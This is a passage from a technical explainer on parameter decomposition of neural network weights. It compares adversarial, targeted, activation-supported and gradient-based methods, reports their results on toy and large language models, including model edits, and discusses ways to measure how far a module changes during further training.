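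3. Adjust a separate set of r values by gradient ascent, in the direction that makes the masked model's outputs differ more from the original ones, and run the model with the resulting masks.
4. Calculate the total loss and adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce it.

The total loss has five terms. In the table, the sums run over all subcomponents, and s is a subcomponent's total of gᵖ over every token in the batch.

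| Loss term | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence between original and masked outputs, with masks chosen to do harm | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence with random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + s), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover size | Average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

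The two reconstruction terms require that any combination of unneeded parts be removable. The random masks keep training from stalling early and from concentrating only on the worst cases. The leftover term has a very large coefficient because it averages the squares of very small numbers.

Importance minimality keeps the number of subcomponents per input low. The exponent p in its penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. With p at 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, which makes the early stages easier to optimize. With p at 0.4, it adds about 0.4, so by the end, reducing small importances to exactly zero lowers the loss much more.

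Frequency minimality addresses a gap in the definition of simplicity, because even a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose one job reads direction a, another reads direction b, and both write direction u. Their sum, u(a + b)ᵀ, still has rank one. If each job matters at 100 tokens and they never matter at the same token, the importance-minimality penalty is the same whether they are merged or separate, because each of those tokens needs one subcomponent. Frequency minimality favors separating them, because its penalty before averaging is 200 · log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the merged version and 2 · 100 · log₂(101), or about 1,332, for the separate version.

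The same arithmetic can split what some people would call a single mechanism. A layer that adds x₁ and x₂ needs only one subcomponent, which reads the direction (1, 1). But if x₁ and x₂ are never both nonzero, the penalty is lower for two subcomponents that each read one number. The coefficient of this term therefore affects how finely the method divides a network. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the formula by arguing that a frequently used subcomponent needs more bits of precision, but they chose it largely by trial and error and say it may not be the best choice.

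The adversarial search also needs limits because, as with learned masks, a search that can fit its removals to one input may only exploit random noise, such as interference from mechanisms that the model isn't really using. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the adversarial r values over from batch to batch as the text changes, and adjust them only three times per step. For evaluation, they start a new search on each batch but apply the same r values to all of its passages. They don't know exactly how much robustness a decomposition needs, and suggest judging this by the removals that someone would realistically want to make.

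Function-preserving changes to the weights leave most of this procedure unaffected. After rescaling a ReLU neuron or rotating the residual stream, making the corresponding change to each u and v gives rank-one pieces that add up to the new weights. Every masked network then computes the same outputs as before, so the same causal importances remain valid. Only the leftover term depends on the scale of the weights, and it matters little once Δ is small. The singular-value penalty in the attribution-based method depends on scale much more directly.

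### Grouping subcomponents into components

A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, but a mechanism may need several such pieces, from the same matrix or from different ones. For example, a mechanism that copies two numbers unchanged can use the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. This matrix is the sum of a piece that reads and writes along (1, 0) and a piece that reads and writes along (0, 1), but it is also the sum of pieces that read and write along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If both numbers are always in use, there is no reason to prefer one split over the other, so the individual pieces mean little and only their sum describes the mechanism.

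Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by looking for the shortest description of which ones the model uses. A group counts as active at a token if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01. For k groups, the cost is

Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of tokens at which group i is active and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name one of the k groups. The term α · rᵢ represents the effort of examining everything in the group.

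For example, suppose there are 1,024 groups, α is 1, and two subcomponents are each active at 100 tokens. In separate groups, their total cost is 200 · (10 + 1) = 2,200. If they are always active together, merging them reduces the cost to about 100 · (10 + 2) = 1,200. If they are never active together, the merged group is active at 200 tokens and its cost is about 2,400, so they should stay separate.

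The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs of groups until only one remains. At each step, it ranks the possible mergers by how much they would reduce the objective it is minimizing, then picks one at random, strongly favoring the best. The randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor grouping. The final components are the groups that existed just before further merging began to raise the objective.

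The choice of α can decide what counts as one module. In the example, when α is 1, the two subcomponents merge if they share more than about a sixth of their active tokens, but when α is 5, they must share more than half. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The method also compares activity only at the same token. In an induction circuit, the subcomponents that form the query and the key may be active at different tokens, so the method could fail to group them even though neither is useful alone.

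Grouping subcomponents only after training makes the removal test stricter than it needs to be. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, the test should only require that the pair can be removed together on inputs that don't require it. But the masks remove each subcomponent separately during training, because the subcomponents haven't been grouped yet.

### Variants that relax the requirements

Three other methods look for directions in the weights but enforce fewer of the four requirements. Targeted decomposition uses only chosen inputs, activation-supported decomposition ties each piece to a feature in the network's activity, and local loss landscape decomposition uses gradients.

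| Method | Adds up to the weights | Few per input | Removable in any combination | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Yes, with a small leftover | Yes | Yes, approximately | Rank one, with a frequency penalty |
| Targeted | Only with a large, unexplained leftover | Yes, not counting the leftover | Yes, but the leftover must stay for other inputs | Rank one, except the leftover |
| Activation-supported | No | Yes | No | Rank one |
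| Local loss landscape | No | Yes, for gradients | No | Low rank |

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute needed for decomposition by explaining only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. Everything else goes into the leftover Δ, which can be as complex as the original matrix. Training alternates between the target data and other text. On the target data, adversarial masks can remove Δ, so the subcomponents have to produce the right outputs without it. On the other text, Δ stays at full strength, while random masks partly remove the subcomponents that the text doesn't need.

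Training needs the other text even though nobody is trying to explain it. Suppose that (1, 1) is the only target input for W. The subcomponent [[3, 0], [3, 0]] gives the right output, (3, 3), but it also returns (3, 3) for (1, −1). Removing it would therefore damage the network's behavior on an input unrelated to the target. If training includes (1, −1) as other data, this subcomponent counts as important there too and incurs the importance penalty. The matrix of 1.5s avoids that penalty because it returns zero for (1, −1). Training then favors this matrix, which is the true mechanism, and leaves the matrix of 0.5s in Δ.

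In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms in its first matrix, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three input features and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them. Five subcomponents per matrix and about 500 training steps were enough, whereas a full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponents per matrix and took 2,500 steps. With a narrow target, the method may combine two mechanisms in the same matrix into one subcomponent if they are always active together, in constant proportion, on the target data. In the runs on two short prompts, the training loss had no frequency penalty, so only the rank-one constraint kept the subcomponents simple.

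A more serious problem, which affects every version of parameter decomposition, is that it can miss redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms can do the same job, an input needs only one, so the penalty on importance favors leaving the other out. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with this property by training two attention layers to copy the same number and randomly switching off one or the other. Their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts, which ended up in Δ. In a targeted decomposition, such parts are effectively lost. Someone who removes the mechanism the decomposition found may wrongly expect the ability to disappear.

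Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that the network's activity shows which ones it uses. Ideally, they would measure how removing each component affects each feature, and favor decompositions in which every component affects only a few features. Their larger experiments have 36,864 components and as many features, so this would mean measuring about 1.36 billion pairs at every training step.

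Their *activation-supported* method pairs each component with one feature instead. An encoder turns the residual stream at each token into a long list of features, of which only about 32 are active on average. A decoder has to reconstruct the residual stream from these features, which encourages them to represent information the stream contains. Each active feature also switches on its paired rank-one component, and the active components together have to reproduce the output of one weight matrix. The error is the squared difference from that matrix's true output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network. This makes it practical to decompose matrices in much larger models, including one with 8 billion parameters.

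Cao and colleagues leave out the losses that make the components add up to the weights and allow any combination of components to be removed. They tried adding these losses and found mixed or negative effects. Without them, the main objective does not exclude the lookup table. If one feature is active for (1, 1) and another for (1, −1), the invented components [[3, 0], [3, 0]] and [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] reproduce the outputs of W exactly for these inputs, with one component active at a time. A real model receives far more inputs than it has components, so it can't have a component for every input, but it could have one for each family of similar inputs. The method therefore supports claims about what a matrix does to the activity it usually receives better than it supports the claim that the components are parts of the matrix.

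*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes gradients instead of the weights themselves. For each input, the method uses the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. It measures how far the two outputs differ and calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect this difference. The method then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient. It keeps only the directions with the largest contributions, and researchers have to choose in advance what fraction to keep.

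In a toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, this method found one direction for each feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for its feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off. The researchers warn that this is harder in networks with more complicated loss functions, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

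These directions show how to change an output, not how the network produces it. For the matrix W, with squared error as the measure, the gradient for (1, 1) with the output for (1, −1) as the reference is proportional to [[1, 1], [2, 2]]. With the roles exchanged, it is proportional to [[1, −1], [2, −2]]. The method would correctly find that one direction reads (1, 1) and the other reads (1, −1), but both write only along (1, 2), the direction of the difference between the two outputs, so no combination of them adds up to W.

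The directions also depend on how the neurons are scaled, because the gradients do. For the neuron that computes 6x, a direction consists mostly of the input weight when the input and output weights are 2 and 3, but almost entirely of the output weight when they are 20 and 0.3.

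## How well decompositions of language models hold up

Nobody knows the mechanisms of a language model in advance, so researchers have to test a decomposition indirectly instead of checking it against known mechanisms, as they can with a toy network. The most detailed results come from the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with the adversarial method. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 matrices, excluding the tables that encode and decode tokens. By the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one millionth.

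An average token needed about 205 subcomponents, with 92 in the last layer and only 19 in the second. For comparison, an ordinary split of 24 matrices, each with a rank of up to 768, would give up to 18,432 rank-one pieces.

### How much of the model the subcomponents reproduce

If the decomposition is right, the model should still predict text well when it keeps only the subcomponents each token needs. The table gives the loss on new text, which is the average of −ln(probability of the correct token), so lower is better. Every row except the first omits the leftover Δ.

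| What the model keeps | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
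| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training that was needed to reach the reduced model's loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps of equal size, so 8% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8,000 steps. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the compute.

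Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8 to 27% with the only other published figure they know of, the 10% recovered when a sparse autoencoder replaced one layer of GPT-4. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's activity as a few active features out of 16 million. They consider their result favorable because they decomposed a whole model. However, the 27% comes from random masks, which leave a completely unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average. When unneeded subcomponents are removed entirely, 8 to 12% is recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that both models had trained for a similarly efficient length of time for their size.

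The researchers also compared the subcomponents with *transcoders*, which replace an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time. Transcoders are usually trained to imitate each MLP separately. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, the subcomponents predicted text better than these transcoders for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting parts.

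The subcomponents lost this advantage when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final outputs. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the subcomponents. But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions in which they were trained. Those trained on the original model's undisturbed activity raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained with such errors had learned to compensate for them, and raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 when the errors were absent. The subcomponents performed about equally well in all conditions.

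### Evidence that the parts belong to the model

If a method produces parts that aren't in the network, it will tend to produce more of them when given more subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use. (This count uses a different threshold from the 9,972 above.) Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. Even the smallest decomposition had about 19,500 subcomponents available, so the experiment shows that the method leaves spare capacity unused, but not what happens when there are too few subcomponents.

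The researchers also checked whether larger runs split existing parts into narrower ones. Of the features in a small transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, which suggests splitting. The same was true of 2.7% of subcomponents. This low figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because the decompositions had low similarity to each other overall, and a subcomponent with no close match in the other run can't have two.

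Runs from different random starting points agree only partly. The researchers paired each direction or subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| What they compared | Average best match | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions written | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Directions read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
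| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of the directions they read and write. A moderate similarity of 0.5 for each direction therefore gives a weak similarity of 0.25 for the whole subcomponent. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the figure only to 0.32.

These values are well above those for untrained subcomponents, so the runs found related structure. But the parts differed between runs, although their number was about the same. Ordinary transcoders agreed much better, at 0.81 for those that replace one layer and 0.61 for those that write to several. Transcoders trained on the final outputs agreed slightly less well than the subcomponents' individual directions, at 0.44 and 0.35.

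Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, "subcomponent 2359 handles emoticons" describes one decomposition, and another may divide the same job differently.

The attention layers offer more direct evidence. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But the decomposition attributes this behavior to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both with substantial weights in several heads. Together they raise the attention scores of recent tokens, and either barely change those of distant tokens or lower them. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible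 difference.

This is good evidence that the behavior extends beyond one head, but it doesn't show that the model implements it as a single mechanism. The method decomposes the query weights of all six heads as one matrix. If several heads read the same direction, their pieces add up to a single rank-one matrix, even if each head learned its piece separately. The query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%, so the method also had few inputs on which it could have distinguished separate pieces.

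Another, more selective query subcomponent responds to most uses of linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here". A query affects attention only if it matches a key, and two key subcomponents respond to those three words. The resulting detector is crude, because a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How much robustness to require

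The strongest evidence against the decomposition comes from searching for harmful removals. The search can remove only what the method has marked as unneeded, so if the markings were entirely correct, no removal would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues ran searches of different lengths and measured the KL divergence from the original model:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
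| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of its 50,277 tokens an equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8, so after 160 search steps the altered model is much worse than random guessing. Random masks on a random selection of matrices gave a divergence of only 0.24, so they miss these failures almost completely. The search during training used only three steps per batch.

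Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be the wrong requirement, because even when a decomposition is correct, an unrestricted search can exploit noise from mechanisms that an input doesn't use. They would require robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make, on the inputs that matter to that person.

The argument is sound for a search that can choose different removals for each input, but the search that reached 40.2 had to use the same removals for all 128 passages in a batch. This makes noise much harder to exploit, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift one output by 0.01, up or down at random. A search tuned to a single input can remove every subcomponent that shifts the output down, which raises the output by about 50. If the same removals have to serve 128 inputs with independent noise, the best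 average shift is about 3.5.

Independent noise therefore becomes about 14 times less useful to the search, but the search still found removals that ruined the predictions. This suggests that at least some of the failure is systematic. It isn't proof, because noise in a real network is not independent, and small shifts in an early layer can grow in later ones. A better test would be to apply the masks found on one batch to new text. If they still did severe damage, noise in the original passages could not explain it.

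The practical standard is reasonable for a small edit, since a researcher can make the edit and measure its side effects. It is less helpful for judging the larger claim that the subcomponents marked as important explain what the model does. One purpose of requiring robustness was to let researchers combine explanations of different inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for that. They expect that a better method could achieve much higher robustness.

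Their study of angle brackets shows how a lenient test can mislead. After the text "<u, v", the intact model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Using causal importances as masks to remove unneeded parts, the researchers found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket correctly. The circuit failed completely when an adversarial search could restore parts of what had been removed.

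A larger circuit, found with adversarial masks, included subcomponents that write the output of the second layer's attention. Removing these from the intact model lowered the probability of the bracket to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but left it at almost exactly 1 when the causal importances were the masks. A researcher who used only the causal importances, the more lenient test, would have concluded that this attention layer wasn't needed.

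### Rewriting one subcomponent

Editing is a useful test because it changes the model's actual weights. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They found six in one MLP matrix of the third layer. For one of these, they replaced the direction it writes with the direction that makes the token "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

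The researchers compared this edit with *low-rank adapters*, which are small trained matrices added to the same weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing other predictions. They measured side effects as the KL divergence on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately on all text where the subcomponent was unimportant.

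An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects near emoticons than the manual edit did, but larger ones across other text. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. However, the adapters also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to them. They also note that this was the first editing technique they tried, and that the remaining layer between the edit and the output may cause some of the side effects. They think the approach is promising mainly when labeled examples are scarce or when the edit itself should be interpretable.

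To make the edit, the researchers kept the direction that the subcomponent reads and replaced the one it writes. The same edit could have worked with any direction that reliably detects emoticons, even one from a separately trained detector. The result is therefore good evidence that the subcomponent reads something specific to emoticons, but weak evidence that its original reading and writing directions together formed one of the model's mechanisms.

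### Removing memorized completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey made an edit that tests both directions. They applied targeted decomposition to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token tables. They targeted two very common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one prompt and others for both.

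Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt suppressed that prompt's completion and changed the model's predictions on other text very little (KL divergence below 0.01). A decomposition trained only on the two prompts also reproduced the right completions, but removing any of its subcomponents caused large side effects.

The researchers then swapped the directions written by two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and the other in an MLP. They left the reading directions unchanged and adjusted the strengths to match. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. These were the only two pairs they tried to swap.

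This is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit because the new outputs came from directions that the decomposition had found. If those directions had not carried information about "np" and "pd", swapping them should not have exchanged the two completions. The swap is still an easy case, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge. Short memorized completions tied to specific tokens are probably easier to isolate than general knowledge.

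They also looked for a broader target in the four-layer model, everything that processes CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. Using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English text, it often just predicted "the".

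These 1,638 subcomponents are enough for much of the model's ability to predict CSS, but they don't form a separate CSS module. Many are also active on other text, so removing them all would damage other abilities. The researchers instead selected subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made the model's predictions of CSS worse and left its predictions of other languages unchanged.

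Two checks suggest that the targeted results are fairly stable. For the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model, two runs from different random starts agreed closely on the directions that the subcomponents read, and somewhat less on the directions that the query and key subcomponents write. The researchers also decomposed each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents found for both prompts together had a strong match in at least one of these decompositions. Narrow targets may make agreement easier, because a few prompts activate only a small part of the model.

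### A comparison on larger models

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues compared their activation-supported method with the adversarial method on three larger models. They decomposed one matrix in each model: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, with an average of 32 components active at a time.

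In the interpretability test, the researchers gave a language model four passages on which a component was active and one passage taken from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the editing tests, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output. They chose one or more of its features as targets, removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on them, and divided the change in the target features by the change in the others. An editing score of 1 means this ratio was no better than after removing the same number of random components.

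| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Interpretability, adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing one feature, activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing one feature, adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing several features, activation-supported | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Editing several features, adversarial | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

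On Gemma-2-2B, the adversarial method's components were no more interpretable than chance, and removing the components chosen for a target worked worse than removing random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that ignoring importances below 0.1 greatly improved interpretability in their own model, making it about as good as for standard transcoders. Cao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1, but the results on the two larger models stayed close to chance. Adding a training signal at the matrix's own output raised the scores only to 0.25 and 0.24.

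These results raise serious doubts about whether the adversarial method scales, but they don't show whether the method itself or the way it was used here caused the problem. The developers of the rival method ran the comparison, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that the adversarial method usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, especially of its learning rates and the penalty on importance.

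The overlap between components also suggests that the Gemma run went badly. Cao and colleagues measured the fraction of tokens on which two components were both active, out of all tokens on which either was active. The average was 0.44 for the adversarial method and 0.03 for their own. With about 32 of 36,864 components active at a time, components with distinct functions should rarely be active on the same tokens. An average overlap of 0.44 means that training had barely separated them. On GPT-2 small, where the overlap was only 0.01, the adversarial method did score above chance on interpretability.

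The editing tests may also favor the activation-supported method, because they measure changes in features right after the edited matrix, which is where that method trains. The adversarial method is trained mainly on final predictions, so its training does less to separate effects that later layers ignore. Even the better scores reflect modest precision. For single-feature edits on Qwen-3-8B, the activation-supported method's ratio of target change to other change was 0.053. This was 6.7 times the ratio for random components, but by this measure the other features still changed more than the target did.

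A simpler method in the same comparison, which treats a transcoder's features as weight components, often did about as well as the activation-supported method. It scored 0.60 for interpretability on Qwen-3-8B and 4.3 for editing one feature on Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.29 for interpretability on Gemma-2-2B. Both methods train on the matrix's own output and activate components through features, which may explain much of the advantage over the adversarial method.

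Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 components. They examined a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped, which completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their components matched several of the circuit's known steps, including detecting the repeated name and reducing attention to it. Removing one pair of query and key components from the weights strongly suppressed the attention pattern behind the second of these steps. Some components were less specific than the known mechanism. For example, one head had a component for "a token that follows a name" but none for the more precise signal "the token after John".

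## Measuring how far a module has changed

Suppose a researcher has chosen a module, whether a group of neurons, a set of weights or a few parameter components, and then trains the network further. If θ denotes the parameters before this training and θ′ the parameters after it, the *weight difference*, Δ = θ′ − θ, records the change in every weight. Whether Δ supports a conclusion such as "the bracket module changed a lot and the rest hardly at all" depends heavily on how the researcher measures the size of the change.

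### Distance and the share of weights altered

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between the module's weights before and after the change. But a shorter distance doesn't always mean a smaller change in function. For the neuron that computes 6x, the change that removed the function moved the weights much less than one that preserved it.

*SVD and VPD*, a blog post by the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude (2026), gives a possible example from a real model. It compares three versions of a 13-billion-parameter language model: pretrained, fine-tuned on instructions, and then further trained on preferences. In the matrices examined, the preference stage moved the weights 4 to 39 times as far as the instruction stage. But in layer 5, the output direction of the largest rank-one piece of the instruction-stage change nearly matched a direction that an earlier probe had used to detect an "authority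 register" (cosine similarity 0.94). No leading piece from the preference stage had a similarity to it above 0.17. If that direction is the module of interest, the smaller change was the relevant one. The evidence is thin, since the match appeared in only one layer and the post reports no test of removing that piece.

Another common measure is the share of weights that changed at all, which depends on how the weights are stored. In bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore leaves the stored value unchanged after rounding, while adding it to a weight of 0.01 does change the stored value. Reinforcement learning can change only a small share of weights, and this rounding may be part of the reason. The share also depends on the coordinates, because rotating the residual stream can turn a change to one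 weight into a change to many. Nor does the share measure how much the module's function changed. Setting the 6x neuron's output weight to zero disables the neuron but changes only half of its weights, while a tiny, harmless adjustment to both weights changes all of them.

### Matching neurons and removing rescaling

Both measures improve if one first removes changes known to have no effect. For ReLU neurons, the first step is to divide each neuron's incoming weights by their root-sum-of-squares and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. The second is to pair each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other before subtracting.

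After the first step, the weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both become (1, 6), so the distance between them is zero. The weights (2, 0) become (1, 0), which is 6 away, so the measure now ranks the two changes correctly. Pairing matters when neurons have changed places. Swapping two neurons with weights (2, 3) and (5, 1) in the same layer changes the layer's weights by a distance of √26, or about 5.1, and pairing reduces this to zero. This step is necessary when comparing networks trained from different random starts. Fine-tuning begins from a shared starting point, so each neuron usually keeps its place.

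Kutomanov pairs neurons by when they are active. The method runs both networks on the same sample of inputs and records which inputs activate each neuron. The distance between two neurons is

1 − (inputs that activate both) / (inputs that activate at least one).

If one neuron is active on inputs 1 to 4 and another on inputs 2 to 5, they share three of the five inputs, so the distance between them is 0.4. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the lowest total distance.

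Kutomanov also uses these distances, rather than the weights, to measure how similar two layers are. That is reasonable for identifying neurons but risky for measuring change. Reducing the 6x neuron's output weight from 3 to 0 doesn't affect when the neuron is active, so the distances would show no change in its layer. The effect could appear only in later layers.

Each architecture needs its own corrections. Zhao and colleagues include one for the last step of a language model, where the softmax function turns each token's score into a probability. Adding the same vector to every token's output weights changes every token's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. With 50,277 tokens and a vector of length 0.01, this moves the weights a Euclidean distance of about 2.2. Attention heads need a different correction, such as comparing the products of the query and key matrices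 instead of the matrices themselves. None of these corrections would remove neurons whose outputs cancel each other.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish changes that preserve the output on every possible input from those that preserve it only on particular data. Corrections based on architecture cover only the first kind, although a researcher may care only about the data the model receives.

### Change in the output

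Comparing outputs requires no list of function-preserving changes, because such changes don't affect the outputs. The method uses two sets of inputs chosen before the extra training, one on which removing the module changes the output and one on which it doesn't. The measure is the average KL divergence from the old outputs to the new ones over each set. If the averages are 0.4 on text with open brackets and 0.001 on other text, training changed how the model handles brackets and had little other effect detectable on these texts.

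These numbers show on which inputs the behavior changed, but a claim about a module is about weights, and the numbers don't identify which weights changed. For example, training might change only the bracket module, so that it also responds to emoticons. The divergence on other text would then rise even though no other weights had changed. Training might instead leave the module alone and change a later layer so that it suppresses closing brackets. The divergence would then appear only on bracket text, as it would if the module itself had changed.

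An average can also hide rare, severe changes. A divergence of 2 on one token in a thousand, and zero on the rest, gives an average of only 0.002. Reporting the largest divergences alongside the average helps reveal such changes.

The result can depend on which "other inputs" are tested. A Goodfire researcher's post, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, gives an example. The researcher tried to destroy a small language model's ability to predict German while preserving its other abilities. They trained low-rank adapters to increase the loss on German, with a penalty for changing predictions on English text from the European Parliament. The adapters trained on 2,048 German tokens did well when judged by that English text. But they often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian, and some runs also damaged its predictions on English text from a different source. The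 researcher had meant to protect everything except German but had mistakenly specified only English. The model could still predict computer code, although the training data didn't include any.

### Fisher-weighted distance

For small changes, one can estimate the KL divergence from the weight difference and the original network alone:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which has one row and one column for each weight. Its entry for weights i and j is the average of

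(∂ log p / ∂θᵢ) · (∂ log p / ∂θⱼ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an output. The average runs over inputs, and for each input over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. The formula weights each direction in parameter space by how much a small step along it changes those predictions.

The 6x neuron again makes a convenient example. Call its input weight w and its output weight a, so that the output is a·w·x, with w = 2, a = 3 and x = 1. The neuron needs a probability distribution, so suppose that the observed output is a·w·x plus random noise with a variance of 1. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means. Raising w by a small amount raises the mean by 3 times that amount, and raising a does so by 2 times. For weights in the order (w, a), this gives

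F = [[9, 6], [6, 4]] and ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ (3Δw + 2Δa)².

A step of (0.02, −0.03) gives 3 · 0.02 − 2 · 0.03 = 0, so it has no effect to leading order. A step of (0.03, 0.02) has the same length but an effect of ½ · 0.13², or about 0.0085. The table compares the measures for these two steps and for the two large moves discussed earlier.

| New weights (w, a) | Distance moved | Distance after removing rescaling | KL divergence | Fisher estimate |
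|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02, 2.97 | 0.036 | 0.0006 | 0.0000002 | 0 |
| 2.03, 3.02 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.00853 | 0.00845 |
| 2, 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 20, 0.3 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 | 1,181 |

The estimate is excellent for the small steps but badly wrong in the last row. The formula describes the network near its starting point, where raising w raises the output, and doesn't capture how the fall in a offsets this over a long move. One remedy is to save many checkpoints during training, calculate √(ΔᵀFΔ) for each short step with an updated F, and add up the results. The length of a gradual slide from (2, 3) to (20, 0.3) that keeps the product at 6 then shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. But this total includes movements that training later reverses, so it measures the distance travelled, which may be much more than the distance between the starting and final networks.

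The estimate can also miss new abilities. Suppose a neuron starts with both weights at zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so every entry of F is zero, and so is the estimated divergence for a move to (2, 3). But the neuron's output has changed from zero to 6x, and the true divergence is 18.

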